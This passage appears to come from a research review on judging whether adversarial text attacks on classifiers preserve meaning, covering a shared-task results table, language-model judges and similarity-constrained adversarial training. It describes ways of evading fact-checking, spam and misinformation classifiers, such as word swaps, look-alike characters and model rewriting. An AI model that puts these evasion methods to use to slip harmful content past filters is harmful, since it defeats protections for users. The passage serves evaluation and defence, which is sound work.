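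For the manual evaluation, the organisers drew 100 successful texts from each team, all from attacks on the RoBERTa fact-checking classifier. One participant and one organiser labelled each of the 600 pairs according to whether the altered text preserved the meaning, changed it or made no sense. Another organiser settled disagreements. Cohen's kappa between the first two annotators was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

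The table's second column covers the whole competition, while the other columns cover only the fact-checking attacks from which the manual sample came. The last column is the share of changed decisions multiplied by the share of sampled texts that kept their meaning. It estimates how often an attempt both fooled the classifier and kept the text's meaning in the readers' judgment.

| Team | Overall BODEGA score | Decisions changed | Semantic score | Meaning kept | Both |
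|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | 0.75 | 100% | 0.82 | 11% | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | 0.71 | 100% | 0.84 | 7% | 7% |
| TurQUaz | 0.49 | 100% | 0.75 | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | 0.48 | 100% | 0.68 | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | 0.38 | 68% | 0.78 | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI | 0.35 | 50% | 0.89 | 99% | 50% |

SINAI, which replaced letters with look-alike characters, came last in the official ranking, but readers ranked it first. The top two teams in the official ranking mainly replaced whole words, and readers ranked them lowest. TextTrojaners did worst with readers, who judged that 7% of its texts kept the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense.

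The two rankings measure slightly different things because the manual evaluation included only successful attacks. SINAI failed to fool the classifier half the time, but this did not lower its rank there. That failure rate explains its poor BODEGA result in fact-checking, since its semantic score on that task was the highest of the six. By the estimate in the last column, MMU_NLP and TurQUaz did best, SINAI was third, and the official winners were still at the bottom.

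The semantic scores are harder to defend. They ranked TextTrojaners second, above MMU_NLP, though readers accepted 7% of TextTrojaners' texts and 96% of MMU_NLP's. Across the six teams, the rank correlation between the average semantic score and the readers' verdicts is 0.09. Six teams are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but a score that tracked meaning should not have ranked TextTrojaners so high.

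The texts are part of the explanation. A fact-checking example consists of evidence from Wikipedia and a claim about it, and changing one year or name can reverse the answer. Przybyła and colleagues chose this domain for the manual evaluation because they thought it was the hardest for automatic scores. BODEGA scores the evidence and the claim separately and averages the two scores. If an attacker changes only the claim, the average can hardly fall below 0.5, even if the new claim is unrelated to the old one.

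TextTrojaners also used BLEURT to choose its answers. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* describes how the team's program looked for several versions that fooled the classifier and kept the one with the highest BLEURT score. This favours texts that BLEURT overrates, so the winning score is weaker evidence of preserved meaning than the same score would be for a text chosen without BLEURT. The team blamed the changed meanings on the language model that supplied new words, because it suggests whatever fits the context, as in BERT-Attack. The team also suspected that deleting words had caused many of the nonsensical texts.

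The 7% and 11% may not be typical of other domains, because a news article usually repeats its message and many word changes leave that message intact. Look-alike characters also succeeded, and readers could see that the words were the same. But Przybyła and colleagues point out that people may refuse to engage with a message that looks distorted, which the competition didn't measure.

### A similarity score from a language model

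A language model can compare two texts and answer a question about them directly. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, November 2025) describes an attack in which a language model rewrites a text and a second copy of the same model rates its similarity to the original from 1 to 10. The attack succeeds only if the rewritten text changes the classifier's decision and scores at least 7 with GPT-4o or 6 with Llama-3-70B.

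They tested the idea on two sentences about a project, one calling it "a complete success" and the other "a complete failure". The pair had a BERTScore of 0.96 and a Universal Sentence Encoder cosine similarity of 0.82, but GPT-4o gave it a 1, the lowest possible score. The older measures handle this kind of reversal worst. A single pair doesn't show how often GPT-4o recognises such reversals.

In another example, the original spam message asks people to call a number about "an important customer service announcement". The rewritten version gives the same number but talks about changes to a monthly bill instead. The BERTScore was 0.83 and the cosine similarity was 0.29. Sultana and colleagues defended the new version because it still serves the attacker's purpose, though a strict reader would say its meaning had changed. They suggest adapting the question they ask the model to the attacker's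 goal. This makes the measure more flexible, but scores out of 10 from different studies may not be comparable.

Llama-3-70B also never gave a score from 3 to 5. It gave dissimilar texts a 1 or 2 and similar ones at least a 6, so a threshold of 3 would have accepted the same texts as a threshold of 6.

Sultana and colleagues manually inspected altered texts and found several errors. Llama-3-70B gave high scores to texts that had kept only fragments of the original. In fake news, the rewriting model sometimes added fictional scenarios without losing points for similarity. Spam messages often lost their links and phone numbers, which a spammer would have to put back. The study does not show how common these errors are or compare any of Llama-3-70B's scores with human ratings.

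### A verdict on whether the meaning is the same

In a May 2026 study of medical questions, Alkaeed and colleagues asked two language models, GPT-5.2 and MedLLaMA3, for a yes-or-no answer instead. The models judged the 1,776 versions that had passed the entailment check described earlier. Their instructions listed what had to stay the same, including the diagnosis, medication, symptoms, test results, severity and any negation.

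The judges rejected 23 versions, and the clinician, who did not see their answers, rejected 15. The study's totals imply that the judges rejected all 15 of those and were too strict in the other eight cases.

The judges agreed with the clinician 99.5% of the time, but a judge that accepted everything would have agreed 99.2% of the time. There were too few bad versions left to test the judges properly. The judges and the entailment models also weren't fully independent checks, because Alkaeed and colleagues used the judges' answers to set the entailment models' minimum probability at 0.85.

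Two-way entailment is also stricter than some attackers need. Changing "win cash now" to "win money now" makes no difference to a spammer, but a strict entailment check would reject the change because money isn't necessarily cash.

*perturber* (Tran, October 2026) presents software that makes controlled changes to text, from typos to full paraphrases, for testing language models. Tran paired a judge's verdict with edit distance. A judge could score well simply by approving texts that had hardly changed, so Tran wanted a second measure to confirm that the wording had changed, one that didn't just duplicate the judge's verdict.

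Llama-3.3-70B judged 313 pairs, three times each. Its rate of "same meaning" verdicts had a rank correlation of 0.57 with cosine similarity and of $-0.37$ with edit distance. Tran concluded that edit distance was the more useful measure to combine with the judge and called it nearly independent of the judge. Edit distance does add more new information than cosine similarity, but a correlation of $-0.37$ is well short of independence.

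A large edit distance lowers a BODEGA score, but Tran considers the judge's favourable verdict more convincing in that case. When the judge accepted paraphrases that changed about half the characters, Tran counted this as strong evidence that they preserved the meaning.

The judge's verdicts are uneven. It accepted every change of layout, punctuation style or padding, and 74% of the changes to words, which included typos and synonyms. It accepted only 15% of the changes meant to alter the content. But it also gave low marks to look-alike characters and similar changes to spelling, although Tran acknowledges that a reader can still recover the meaning. These low marks look like a mistake, because readers in the CLEF competition accepted 99% of SINAI's texts, but Tran takes them as a sign that the judge discriminates between changes. The judge also approved a change that altered the question,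 from "What is the capital of France" to one beginning "Why did the capital of France".

Tran did not compare the judge's verdicts with human ones, and asking the judge three times tests only whether its answers are stable. The pairs came from only six original texts, and Tran presents the figures as a demonstration that the method works, not as a reliable score for each kind of change.

### A label from a language model

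In *LBA* (July 2026), Guo, Zhong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to classify each altered text, and counted the text as consistent if GPT-4o still chose the original label. They also asked GPT-4o whether it fully understood the text. The table shows their results for texts that had fooled a BERT classifier under the tightest query limit, and two older measures for the same attack.

| Texts | Words changed | Sentence-encoder similarity | Original label, before and after | Fully understood |
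|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences about films | 14.0% | 0.85 | 91.5% → 66.2% | 38.0% |
| News topics | 14.3% | 0.85 | 89.4% → 87.4% | 15.5% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 8.2% | 0.93 | 98.4% → 94.7% | 32.4% |
| Film reviews | 4.2% | 0.97 | 93.3% → 91.9% | 68.0% |

By the older measures, the attack altered the film sentences and the news texts equally. But judging by GPT-4o's answers, the film sentences often lost their label, while the news texts almost always kept theirs, even though GPT-4o fully understood less than a sixth of them. A few surviving words can be enough to show that a text is about sport. The study gives no comparable figure for unaltered texts, so we can't tell how much of the poor understanding the attack caused.

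The consistency rate shows only that the attack preserved the label, which human studies had already found to be a much weaker condition than preserving meaning. Guo and colleagues nevertheless describe the rate as evidence that their attack preserves meaning.

The study checks this narrower use against human labels. Ten volunteers labelled the sentiment of 50 texts from each of five attacks on two of the data sets. In all ten comparisons, the share of texts they gave the original label was within about four percentage points of GPT-4o's. The volunteers' texts came from attacks with a higher limit on queries, so they and GPT-4o did not label the same texts. The similar averages are encouraging, but they don't show that GPT-4o and a person would agree about a particular text.

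Researchers now use language-model judges alongside the older measures. Guo and colleagues still use modification rate and sentence-encoder similarity for their main comparisons. Sultana and colleagues argue against BERTScore and sentence encoders but report both. The 2025 *BeamAttack* paper reports the share of words changed, which averaged 4.8% for news articles. These scores take little computation and allow comparison with earlier work, even if they measure meaning imperfectly.

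### Cosine similarity in the attacker's problem

Similarity can also guide an attack while it is running. Guo and colleagues' program searches for texts with a high value of

$$Q = 0.25\,S + 0.50\,C + 0.15\,G + 0.10\,P.$$

$S$ is the cosine similarity of the sentence vectors, and $C$ is the reduction in modification rate compared with a rough first attempt. $G$ is 1 if the latest change adds no grammatical errors and 0 if it does. $P$ depends on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. As printed, $P$ rises with perplexity and would reward less fluent text, which is presumably an error in the formula. In a weighted sum, a gain in one quantity can offset a loss in another, so the program may accept a less similar sentence if it changes fewer words. As with TextTrojaners and BLEURT, a high similarity score is weaker evidence of similar meaning when the attack has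 searched for high scores.

A defender can use the same similarity as a limit in adversarial training, where a classifier learns from simulated attacks. If $E$ turns a text into a sentence vector and $f$ is the classifier's maliciousness score, the simulated attacker solves

$$\min_{x'} \; f(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \cos\big(E(x'), E(x^A)\big) \ge \tau.$$

The threshold $\tau$ replaces the cost budget in Li and Vorobeychik's game. Unlike their equivalence classes, it needs no list of synonyms, and it can allow a reworded sentence as easily as a single word swap. However, if the attacker searches over vectors instead of texts, the solution may be a vector that no sentence produces. Attacks on other feature vectors have the same problem.

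Sultana and colleagues' two examples show how hard it is to choose $\tau$. The rewritten spam message had a cosine similarity of 0.29, and the reversed sentence about the project had 0.82. Any threshold low enough to allow the first also allows the second. With a threshold between the two scores, the defender trains against reversals that no spammer would send and leaves out a rewritten message that a spammer could use.

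Sentence vectors have a related weakness when a defender uses them to detect altered messages. A well-chosen synonym barely changes the vector, so a detector that looks for such changes can miss it, even if that one word gets the message past a filter that scores words.
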